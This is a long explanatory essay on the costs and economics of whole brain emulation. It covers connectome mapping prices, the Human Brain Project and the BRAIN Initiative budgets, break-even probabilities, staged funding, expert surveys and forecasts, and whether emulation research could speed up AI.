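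In all four of Moravec's cases, computers cost the same $100 million a year. The dates get earlier only because fewer people share the computing. The researchers could instead link the original 1,000 workstations into one machine and take turns on it. That machine would reach 10^8 MIPS after ten halvings, in year 10. Each researcher would get less than nine hours a year on it, and the calculation assumes that linking the machines wastes no speed, an assumption that Moravec's experience with the Connection Machine contradicts. Even so, sharing is a better way to get a big computer than firing people.

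Moravec didn't believe his own result for ten researchers, because they would have to make in 140 researcher-years the discoveries that the full staff made in 20,000. He thought that many contributions depended on luck, so a field needed enough people trying things. He also expected the machine to take several more years to become affordable to most people, because few uses would justify a cost of $10 million a year.

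Hanson said the model also needed to include the number of trials required for success, the cost of each trial, and how the rate of successful trials depended on both researchers and computing. He said one could then calculate the best research plan. If adding workers did not reduce efficiency, he said, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

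Moravec's figures show why that plan looks attractive. He treated $200 million a year as a 10% return on $2 billion of capital. If the field did no research and reinvested the return, the capital would grow to $13.5 billion in 20 years. At the same wages, that would pay for 67,000 researchers and their workstations for a year, more than three times the 20,000 researcher-years in his first case.

The plan fails if researchers have to learn from one another's results, because 67,000 people can't do 20 years of successive experiments in one year. It would also need 67,000 trained people, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that brain emulation has fewer than 500 specialists. The field would lose even those if it stopped work for 20 years.

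### Starting now or waiting

Moravec was happy to work steadily towards AI around 2020. Computing power grew exponentially with time but only in proportion to money, so a hugely expensive crash project might have brought AI only a few years sooner.

Anyone who wants to map a brain faces the same choice. Suppose a project receives $2 billion a year to map a human brain, and the price starts at $1 per neuron and halves every five years. Nobody has reached $1 per neuron yet, but the cost of connectomes has historically halved at that pace.

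If the project maps neurons as the money arrives, the number mapped after T years is

(annual budget / starting price) × h/ln 2 × (2^(T/h) − 1)

where h is the halving time. This reaches 86 billion after 14 years. If the project saves its money instead and buys the whole map at once, it can afford

(annual budget / starting price) × T × 2^(T/h)

neurons, which reaches 86 billion after only 10.3 years.

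| Plan | Mapping starts | Mapping ends | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map as the money arrives | Now | Year 14.0 | $28.0 billion |
| Save, then map over five years | Year 6.9 | Year 11.9 | $23.8 billion |
| Save, then map all at once | Year 10.3 | Year 10.3 | $20.6 billion |

A project that saves its money finishes before one that starts buying early, because it avoids the high early prices. Even allowing five years for mapping the brain, it finishes two years sooner and spends $4.2 billion less.

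This result depends on prices falling while the project does nothing. That was a fair assumption for Moravec, since banks, games companies and governments were paying for faster computers. But hardly anyone except brain researchers pays for better ways to trace neurons. If the price stayed at $1 because nobody was working to lower it, the saver's $20.6 billion in year 10.3 would buy less than a quarter of the map.

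The project could instead spend some of its money on lowering the price. Suppose spending $200 million a year on better methods shortens the time the price takes to halve from five years to four. The project then saves only $1.8 billion a year, but it can afford the map after 9.4 years, almost a year earlier than if it only saved and waited. The effect on the halving time is invented, but it illustrates what a small research programme has to achieve to repay its cost.

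Zanichelli and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers first collect complete data on worms, fish and flies, to find out which biological details an emulation needs, while engineers make mapping cheaper for mammals. A mistake about the necessary details costs far less in a fly than in a human. They also suggest long-term funding for start-ups and focused research organisations, which concentrate on one engineering task, because academic laboratories are less suited to building shared equipment and datasets.

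Waiting is also politically difficult. After five years, the project that started at once would have mapped 14 billion neurons, while the one that saved its money would have nothing to show its funders. Public agencies can rarely save up money anyway. The European Union released its money for the Human Brain Project in four phases, and the US Congress sets the BRAIN Initiative's budget one year at a time.

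### What the Human Brain Project bought

The Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023. Its founder, Henry Markram, who had led the Blue Brain project, said the new project could reconstruct and simulate a human brain at the level of cells within a decade. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the project was promised €1 billion and received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU.

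Official accounts differ on who paid the Human Brain Project's €607 million. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), a review for the European Commission, describes all of it as EU funding. But the project's own *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* says the figure includes partners' contributions, which is consistent with an EU contribution of €406 million. The EU therefore probably paid about two thirds of the total.

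The project spread its money across many researchers with modest resources, much as in Moravec's first case. About 500 scientists at 155 institutions took part. If they had all worked on it for the full ten years, €607 million would have come to about €121,000 per scientist per year, which would have left little for large equipment after wages. Laboratories competed for grants in each phase, and members complained that the results were fragmented.

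The project's goals also changed in 2014, when Markram and two other directors cut much of the research on cognition. A network of 18 laboratories left the project, more than 150 scientists signed a protest letter, and the board replaced the three directors in 2015. According to Pipa and colleagues, the mediators' recommendations included choosing concrete objectives that the project could reach in time and concentrating on fewer activities.

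The project produced an atlas of about 200 brain areas and a model of one part of the hippocampus with 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses, but it did not simulate a whole human brain. It also developed SpiNNaker and another brain-inspired computing system into services that outside researchers can use. Its epilepsy researchers started a trial with 356 patients to test whether models built from the patients' brain scans can help surgeons find where seizures begin.

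The Human Brain Project's main legacy is EBRAINS, an online collection of brain data and simulation tools. In March 2023, the European Commission rejected a request for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running, but a new project began with that amount in January 2024. Pipa and colleagues concluded that enough information existed to build large models, but that simulating them cell by cell took more computing than most researchers could get.

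Critics differ on whether this was good value. Fred Wolf, a physicist who left after signing the protest letter, expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work and saw none. Timothy O'Leary of the University of Cambridge told Scientific American that the project might never have won its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". If he is right, competition for large grants favors projects that promise more than the grants can fund.

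The outcome is weak evidence of whether a properly funded emulation would work. €607 million is about $670 million at the exchange rate Scientific American uses, or less than 0.8 cents for each neuron in a human brain. The project never tried to map a whole brain's synapses, and could not have afforded to at any price researchers have achieved.

### The BRAIN Initiative's changing budget

The US BRAIN Initiative, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), pays for tools and research across neuroscience, including catalogues of cell types and maps of connections. Human brain emulation has never been its goal. Its money comes from the regular NIH budget and the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set a different sum for each year until 2026.

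| Fiscal year | Regular budget | Cures Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $468 million | $152 million | $620 million |
| 2023 | $230 million | $450 million | $680 million |
| 2024 | $230 million | $172 million | $402 million |
| 2025 | $230 million | $91 million | $321 million |
| 2026 | $234 million | $195 million | $429 million |
| 2027, if the regular budget stays the same | $234 million | Nothing | $234 million |

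The figures to 2025 come from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*. When the Cures Act payment jumped in 2023, Congress cut the regular budget by $238 million. It did not restore that money when the payment fell the next year, so the total dropped by more than half in two years. Congress had known the Cures Act amounts since 2016, so it could have foreseen the drop.

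The Society for Neuroscience (2026) reported that BRAIN Initiative funding partly recovered in 2026, rising by $108 million. The Transmitter explained that most of this came from a scheduled rise in Cures Act money, and only $4 million from an increase in the regular budget. In spring 2026, 150 organisations asked Congress for $468 million for the following year, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*. That would return the regular budget to its 2022 level.

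Such swings are especially hard on mapping projects. A laboratory can postpone buying a microscope, but it can't easily rehire trained proofreaders it lays off in a lean year. Over the five years to 2026, the initiative received about $2.45 billion. This was more than twice the top of Zanichelli and colleagues' range for a full mouse programme, but the initiative had to divide it among all its research.

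### What Stanford's digital brain will model

On 2 November 2026, Stanford University announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. The team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The investor Mark Stevens and his wife Mary are funding the project, with additional money from the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai, but Stanford would not say how much.

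The Stanford Digital Brain Project will train an artificial neural network to predict brain activity from two kinds of recording, rather than model every neuron. The first kind comes from a 7-tesla brain scanner with a resolution of about a millimetre (Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, *Stanford Digital Brain Project*, 2026). A cubic millimetre of human brain holds about 70,000 neurons on average. The second kind comes from a helmet that detects the brain's magnetic fields, which follows activity by the millisecond but locates it less precisely than the scanner does.

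The team hopes that a model that matches both recordings and people's behaviour will predict activity in finer detail than either instrument can measure. This will be hard to confirm, because a match to brain scans is weak evidence about single neurons, as it was for the Fudan simulation. Electrode recordings from surgical patients could test it in a few parts of the brain.

Working at this scale makes the project affordable. At the $1,000 an hour quoted earlier for 7-tesla scanning, all 14,000 hours would cost $14 million, not counting staff and computing. The result may help doctors choose treatments, but it won't map the wiring an emulation would need. The work had barely begun by 11 November, when the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants (Chan, 2026, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*).

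### Why money for computers does not pay for maps

Brain research receives very little funding compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that the largest technology companies are spending in 2026, mostly on data centres for AI.

| Project or purchase | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fruit fly map, once proofreading is nearly automatic | Low hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| Mouse programme, including the map | $100 million to around $1 billion |
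| First human map | About $100 billion |
| Human Brain Project, ten years | €607 million |
| BRAIN Initiative, fiscal 2026 | $429 million |
| Stanford Digital Brain Project | Undisclosed |
| AI supercomputers at two US laboratories, proposed for fiscal 2027 | $1.2 billion |
| Technology companies' capital spending, 2026 | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

The fly and human figures are Schons's estimates, and both depend on methods that nobody has yet used on a whole brain. If his human estimate is right, one year of the companies' spending would pay for the map several times over.

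Governments also favour computers. *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026) describes a budget proposal with $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers and a $5 billion cut to the NIH. The supercomputer money is nearly three times the BRAIN Initiative's 2026 budget. It was only a proposal, and Congress had rejected nearly identical research cuts the year before.

A company can recover the price of a data centre by selling AI services or renting out the machines, but a brain map has no obvious customers, and researchers usually expect to get the data free. AI also lacked obvious customers in 1998, when David Villa, another reader of Moravec's paper, asked why nobody spent $20 million to reproduce human intelligence. Moravec answered that it would take hundreds of millions and that funders saw no need for it. Physicists who wanted to split atoms also struggled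 to get support until governments wanted a bomb.

Moravec expected commercial robots to attract investment far larger than any government programme. Commercial investment did grow that large, but most of it has gone to data centres instead of robots.

If mapping costs $1 per neuron, the map for emulating a human brain would cost about 40 times as much as the computer for the spiking model. Free use of that computer would therefore cut their combined cost by only 2.4%.

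A mouse project would have the same problem. AI companies could run a mouse-sized network now, but nobody has a complete mouse connectome to load into it. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* says that simulating a mouse brain takes 1 to 2 terabytes of memory and 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s. That would require at most 125 of the accelerators priced earlier, running at peak speed, and would cost about $10 million including the building. The program might use only 2% of that speed and so need 50 times as many accelerators, but AI companies own far more than that.

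AI chips can do one part of the mapping, tracing neurons through the images. Aligning the images and tracing neurons through them made up only 4 to 10% of Wellcome's 2023 cost estimate for a mouse brain map, so free computing would have saved at most that much. AI research could save much more by replacing human proofreaders with software such as PATHFINDER, but laboratories would still have to produce the images.

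The field is also too small to use a sudden large increase in funding well. Spending $100 billion on a human map over ten years would mean $10 billion a year, or $20 million a year for each of today's roughly 500 specialists. A funder with that much money would have to spend the first years training people and building microscopes. The field could use more of the money later, which is another reason to begin with flies and mice.

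Rapid progress in AI may weaken the case for funding brain emulation. Schons took up the field mainly because he hoped that AI systems modelled on human brains would share human values. He is less sure of that now because AI is developing so quickly, and he puts more weight on medicine and basic science. Funders who mainly want safer AI may conclude that a map of the human brain would arrive too late to help.

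## What chance of success would justify the cost

A human brain emulation project could cost $100 billion and produce nothing that works. It might still be worth funding if success were valuable enough.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a project costs C, success is worth V and failure is worth nothing. If p is the chance of success, the expected benefit is p × V, which equals the cost when

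p = C / V

The break-even probability is the project's cost divided by what success would be worth. A $100 billion project needs a 1% chance of success if the result would be worth $10 trillion, and a 10% chance if it would be worth $1 trillion.

Futurists came close to this calculation without writing it down. In April 2000, Hanson listed what to measure about uploading, including costs and rates of progress, but not how likely success had to be. *How much money will be available for the most well-funded neuromorphic AI*, a page from the forecasting website The Uncertain Future, suggested that a rich backer such as Microsoft's Paul Allen might fund brain-inspired AI for its large potential, even without an excellent chance of success. It estimated the money for computers at about $30 million. If success were worth $10 trillion, spending that much would break even at about a one in 330,000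 chance of success.

The simple formula leaves out the useful things a failed project usually produces, such as maps or better microscopes. If these are worth S, the break-even probability becomes (C − S)/(V − S), so an S of $20 billion would lower it from 1% to 0.8%. The formula also leaves out delay. If success comes 30 years after the spending and the funder discounts the future at 3% a year, $10 trillion is worth about $4.1 trillion today, which raises the break-even probability from 1% to 2.4%.

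A funder should also count only the difference its money makes. If the project has a 4% chance of success without this funder and a 5% chance with it, the money buys one percentage point. If the funder's next best option returns five dollars for every dollar spent, the emulation project has to match that, which raises a break-even chance of 1% to 5%.

### Paying in stages

A project that can stop early needs a much lower chance of success to justify its cost. In an example with invented numbers, success is worth $1 trillion. A first stage costs $1 billion and has a 10% chance of working. If it works, a second stage costs $99 billion and has a 50% chance of working.

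| Plan | Expected cost | Chance of success | Expected benefit | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit everything at once | $100 billion | 5% | $50 billion | Loses $50 billion |
| Stop if the first stage fails | $10.9 billion | 5% | $50 billion | Gains $39.1 billion |

Both plans are equally likely to succeed, but the staged plan does better because nine times out of ten the first stage fails and the $99 billion isn't spent. Once the first stage has worked, the second is worth $401 billion on average, so a first stage costing $1 billion would break even with only a 0.25% chance of success. The second stage still needs a 9.9% chance to break even.

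The first stage is useful only if its result could change whether the funder pays for the second. If the second stage had only a 5% chance of success even after the first stage succeeded, it would cost $99 billion for an expected benefit of $50 billion. The funder should then stop whatever the first stage's result, and the $1 billion spent on it would be wasted.

The funder also has to be willing to stop if the first stage fails. In the example, carrying on would waste $99 billion. If there is more than a 44% chance that politics or pride will keep a failed project going, the staged plan loses money on average too. This is a real danger for large public projects, because they employ many people who don't want to hear that the work has failed.

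Schons proposes working in stages, starting with about $100 million for an animal with fewer than a million neurons, most likely a zebrafish. He expects a well-tested emulation of its brain within three to eight years. If that worked, a convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion in the 2030s, and the first human one tens of billions. He gives no chances of success, so those in this table are invented, as is the choice of $50 billion for the human stage.

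| Stage | Cost | Chance of reaching it | Chance it works | Expected spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish or fly | $100 million | 100% | 50% | $100 million |
| Mouse | $1 billion | 50% | 30% | $500 million |
| Human | $50 billion | 15% | 20% | $7.5 billion |

The whole plan has a 3% chance of success and an expected cost of $8.1 billion, so it breaks even if a human emulation is worth $270 billion. A funder who committed the full $51.1 billion in advance would need the emulation to be worth $1.7 trillion to break even.

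The choice of first animal matters because a funder who failed on the worm might give up on methods that would have worked on a fish. The worm has the fewest neurons, but Schons points out that its head swings nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls, and no software can track the neurons through all its contortions.

### How likely success is

A funder needs to know the chance of success for a particular budget. Most published estimates are for easier questions, such as whether emulation is possible in theory or when somebody will achieve it.

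The best evidence on whether brain simulation is possible is a 2024 survey of 312 neuroscientists, reported in *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025). Of these, 33 had published on the physical traces of memory, and 279 had work listed at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Respondents imagined that researchers had a perfectly preserved animal brain, a detailed map of its structure, and recordings of activity from other animals of the same species. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that these would in theory be enough to build an emulation that behaves as if it had the original animal's long-term memories. The median rose to 62% if researchers had also recorded from that animal's own brain cells.

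Respondents disagreed about whether a preserved brain would hold enough information to decode at least some memories. Their median estimate of the probability was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. About 70% of respondents agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections, but respondents didn't agree on which physical details a scan would have to capture.

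In the same survey, the median respondent gave a human emulation a 10% chance of existing by 2075, 50% by 2125 and 90% by 2200. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the median estimate of only 62% that a full map and recordings would be enough, because anyone 90% sure that an emulation will exist by 2200 must think it at least 90% likely to be possible. Respondents may have had other methods in mind. The median dates are also coarse, because respondents had to choose from a short list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125.

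Only 12% of the memory researchers and 7% of the conference group replied. The invitation said that the survey was about the neuroscience of memory and didn't mention emulation, which makes it less likely that emulation enthusiasts were overrepresented in the replies. Doctors were more sceptical about a related idea. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* found that 28% of them considered it plausible that preservation could allow some form of revival, and 47% considered it implausible.

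The median dates from Sandberg's simulated scenarios are misleading on their own because they leave out the scenarios in which computing never became cheap enough. His median is 2064, but a fifth of scenarios never produced an emulation, so the chance of one by that date is 40%. With an older set of computing prices, the median was 2059, but 51% of scenarios never produced one, so the chance by that date was about 25%. All these figures assume that a scan contains enough information and that somebody can work out how to interpret it. Sandberg thought nobody could estimate the probability of that.

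In his blog post *Computing cost floor soon*, Hanson complained that the model makes the price of computing hit a permanent floor too early. The criticism is fair, but Sandberg's version without a floor gave the later median of 2115.

An emulation also needs something to see, hear and control. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) therefore counts a simulated body and surroundings as a fourth requirement, besides the three in Sandberg's model. If each of the four had an independent 70% chance of being ready by some date, the chance of all four being ready by then would be about 24%.

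Forecasting websites give figures as far apart as 1.5% and 80%, largely because they ask different questions. Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* stood at 1.5% in December 2024, with 429 forecasters. It resolves as yes only if a functioning, lasting and sane emulated human comes before any other human-level AI, so a forecaster could be certain that emulation will arrive eventually and still answer 1%. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work) also stood at 1.5%, but with only 49 forecasters and a range from 0.1% to 30%.

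The 80% comes from *Human whole brain emulation before 2100?*, a small play-money market on Manifold. It resolves yes if more than 75% of philosophers of mind agree that an emulated person has kept their identity, and reaching that agreement could take longer than building the emulation. Manifold's *Before what year will a human brain (mind) be successfully uploaded* had six traders, too few to tell us much.

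| Source | What the estimate covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Possible in theory from a preserved brain | 40% |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | The same, with earlier recordings from that brain | 62% |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | A human emulation by 2075 | 10% |
| Sandberg | A human emulation by 2064 | 40% of scenarios |
| Metaculus | Emulation before any other human-level AI | 1.5% |
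| Metaculus | Uploading within five years of AGI | 1.5% |
| Manifold | A person emulated, identity intact, before 2100 | 80% |

None of these figures is the chance that $100 billion would be enough. Sandberg's scenarios are the closest, but their budgets cover only the computer. The neuroscientists' estimate of 10% by 2075 is perhaps the most useful starting point for a project lasting several decades. A large budget should raise that chance, though nobody knows by how much.

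Nobody knows which measurements the budget must cover. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue about a proposed crash programme, one participant thought the main obstacle was labelling the proteins in neurons' membranes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on whether emulation could make AI safer, puts the cost of learning how neurons change over time at about $100 million if a million measurements are enough, and $5 to $10 billion if 100 million measurements are needed.

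### What a successful emulation would be worth

The largest valuations come from the idea of copying workers. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) starts from a world where people can upload themselves before anyone builds human-level AI. A firm could then copy a good worker as easily as it copies a file. Hanson expected the number of uploads to grow quickly and wages to fall, while total wealth rose.

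Emulation would be worth $10 trillion if, for example, ten million emulated workers each produced $50,000 a year more than they cost to run, for 20 years. Falling wages make this harder to reach, because each extra copy would earn less than the one before. Much of the gain would also go to customers and the owners of computers rather than to whoever paid for the first emulation.

Running costs are a bigger obstacle. The computer priced earlier for a spiking model costs about $53,000 per simulated hour, even if it runs in real time. The memo's estimate is $40,000 for a more detailed model that also learns. Metaculus' *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* (2019) has a median forecast of $7,223 an hour from 41 forecasters, with half of their combined probability between $110 and $368,000. An emulated worker would lose money every hour it ran until the price fell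 from $53,000 to the $50 an hour at which Grace (2015) valued a human replacement. That would take ten halvings, or 35 years at one halving every three and a half years.

Hanson's workers also have to keep the skills and memories of the people they came from. Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains, so they wouldn't preserve anyone's personality. Such a model might be valuable for research, but it wouldn't be an emulation in the sense used here, and an employer couldn't assume it knew how to do anybody's job. Multiplying the chance of building a generic model by the value of copying a skilled person would therefore be a mistake.

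Medical and scientific benefits are smaller but easier to reach. Schons hopes that researchers could try some experiments on a model before doing them in living brains. One use would be in mental health, where the link between firing neurons and symptoms is poorly understood. A good mouse model could help even if a human emulation never worked. These benefits belong in S, the value of the project's by-products. If S were $50 billion, a $100 billion project worth $10 trillion would need only half the chance of success to justify its cost.

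AI could remove much of the value of an emulation by providing the same benefits first. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI will provide 90% of the benefits before an emulation is ready. The expected value then falls by 81%, from $10 trillion to $1.9 trillion, and the break-even probability rises from 1% to 5.3%. The value of Hanson's workers would fall the most, because the 20,000 AI chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, by the memo's estimate.

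The discount should be smaller for benefits that depend on facts about human brains. An AI system can't deduce a person's memories without measuring that person's brain, and drug researchers will still need data on real neurons. Advanced AI could make the emulation cheaper by tracing neurons and designing experiments, which is a reason to wait. But Schons doubts that AI would speed up the whole project as much as it speeds up individual steps, because many steps involve handling tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows.

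### A cost-effectiveness estimate

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* covers only whether funding emulation now would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, and leaves out wages and medicine. It measures the reduction in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, per billion dollars. The memo estimates 0.3 basis points per billion dollars for a $100 million investment, which would therefore lower the risk by 0.03 basis points, or three in a million.

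In the memo's scenario, AGI arrives before brain emulation, and governments agree to halt further AI development. Researchers use the AI they already have to build emulations of trusted people, who then help to make more advanced AI safe. The work takes about 12 months, and the halt could collapse before the work is finished. Spending on emulation today helps only if it saves enough time for the work to finish before the halt ends.

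The memo assumes that $100 million saves 0.3 months. If the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, building the emulations takes T months and the investment saves Δ months, the chance that the saved time makes the difference is roughly

hΔ × e^(−hT)

A very stable halt makes this small because there is no hurry, and a very fragile one makes it small because the halt collapses long before the emulations are ready. The chance is highest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT), or 0.9% for these numbers. The memo lowers it to 0.3%, since the halt is unlikely to last exactly the right length of time. The rest is multiplication:

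0.3% × 1% × 1,000 basis points = 0.03 basis points

The 1% is the chance that the world agrees to a halt and that emulations are useful during it. The 1,000 basis points (ten percentage points) are the reduction in risk if emulations arrive in time.

| Investment | Time saved | Basis points per billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.15 months | 1.5 |
| $100 million | 0.3 months | 0.3 |
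| $1 billion | 0.5 months | 0.05 |

The memo assumes that spending a hundred times as much money saves only about three times as much time, so the returns shrink quickly. It concludes that $10 million might be worth spending but $1 billion would not be.

All the factors are guesses. If three of them could each be three times too high or too low, the answer for $100 million could be anything from 0.01 to 8. The memo calls its framework "deliberately very stylized", so the 0.3 is better read as an example than a measurement.

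The time saved is the easiest factor to question. The memo assumes that working out how neurons behave will take longest, that this work needs near-AGI capabilities, and that today's research can do little to shorten it. It predicts that mouse scanning won't delay the project because it can be done in parallel. But it also argues that researchers should emulate at least one complete mouse, and perhaps other animals, before destroying a human brain. Finishing a mouse programme before AGI could remove some of that testing from the schedule. If that saved three months instead of about a week, the estimate would rise about tenfold, to 3.

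The assumed benefit could easily be too high. Reducing the risk by ten percentage points requires emulated people to be more trustworthy than the AI systems available by then, which is doubtful even by the memo's own account. Drugs and lack of sleep can change a person's judgement through fairly small changes in brain chemistry. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might behave like someone permanently drunk, and its builders might not find out for months.

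The estimate also doesn't settle whether emulation is worth funding for other reasons, because it excludes the value of medical research and of anything emulations might do after advanced AI arrives.

### Whether the research could do harm

Some people who worry about extinction from AI think research towards emulation is harmful, even though a finished emulation would be very useful. They argue that nobody can build a complete emulation without first understanding parts of the brain. If those parts include whatever makes people good at learning, AI companies could copy them long before anyone finished the emulation. The companies would get more capable AI without the human values that make emulation attractive as a route to safe AI. Since most projects would stop between 5% and 95% of the way, they would usually do harm.

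This changes the break-even formula. If failure does damage worth H, the project needs

p = (C + H)/(V + H)

If the project costs $100 billion and success is worth $10 trillion, the break-even probability of success is 1%. If failure would also cause $1 trillion in damage, it rises to 10%. This damage also weakens the case for doing the project in stages, because stopping halfway normally limits the loss, but here the damage comes from a half-finished project.

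The usual reply is that some parts of the work are much safer than others. Steven Byrnes argued in 2023 that mapping the brain's connections is good from the point of view of AI risk. The resulting map, called a connectome, doesn't reveal the brain's learning rules, which AI companies would most want to copy.

This reply is good for a project that stops at maps but weaker for one that goes on to build an emulation. An emulation that can't learn will stop behaving like a person within minutes, so someone has to find the learning rules eventually. *Examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* gives reasons to doubt that anyone can upload a brain without understanding its algorithms. In a comment on it, a participant in an emulation workshop describes his group's plan to skip the detailed neuroscience and aim for a system that merely functions like a brain. That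 might be cheaper, but it is close to what the critics fear, because a system trained to perform like a brain might not have human values.

The history of AI gives some reason to think that emulation research poses little danger of speeding up advanced AI. The memo classifies 20 major ideas in modern AI and finds that neuroscience strongly influenced only two, the original concept of a neural network and the convolutional networks used to recognise images. From this and spending figures, it estimates that $100 million for emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day.

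That estimate assumes emulation research helps AI about as much, dollar for dollar, as other neuroscience into how the brain computes. The critics think it would help far more, because emulation researchers deliberately look for the mechanisms that make brains work. They say neuroscience has a poor record of helping AI so far because neuroscientists haven't yet understood enough for AI companies to copy. Past results can't settle the disagreement, because the danger depends on how much a partly successful project would reveal, and no project has got far enough to test that.

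### Tiny chances and vast values

The break-even formula can justify almost any project if the assumed value of success is large enough. Suppose a promoter claims that a successful emulation would be worth $10,000 trillion, because emulated people could thrive for millions of years. A $1 billion project would then break even with a one in ten million chance of success. At one in ten billion, the expected benefit would be only $1 million, so the decision would depend entirely on a difference in probability that no evidence could detect.

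In the 2026 memo's example, spending $100 million reduces the risk of extinction by three in a million. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 24,000 lives saved at about $4,200 each, which would be remarkably cheap. But the estimate is the product of several guesses, and small changes to a few of them would make it ten times better or worse. The cost per life is low mostly because extinction would kill so many people, so it is little evidence that emulation research would help prevent it.

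Choosing among many such projects makes the problem worse. If a funder compares 1,000 proposals with tiny chances of success, some estimates of those chances will be too high and some too low. The proposal at the top of the list will probably be one with a badly overestimated chance. The larger the possible errors, the more the ranking depends on them rather than on the proposals' merit.

An estimate that counts a tiny chance of vast benefit should also count any tiny chance of vast harm. If a project has a one-in-ten-million chance of producing $10,000 trillion of benefit and the same chance of causing $10,000 trillion of damage, the two cancel out. One argument is that such damage could happen if AI companies copied the brain's learning rules.

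Moderate chances of success are easier to check than tiny ones. If a funder thinks a $100 million attempt to emulate a fish has a 10% chance of working, the result will be known within years, and other ambitious projects in biology offer some comparison. If 10% were right, thirty such attempts would all fail only about 4% of the time, so thirty failures in a row would be strong evidence that the estimate was too high. They would be almost no evidence against a claimed chance of one in ten million.
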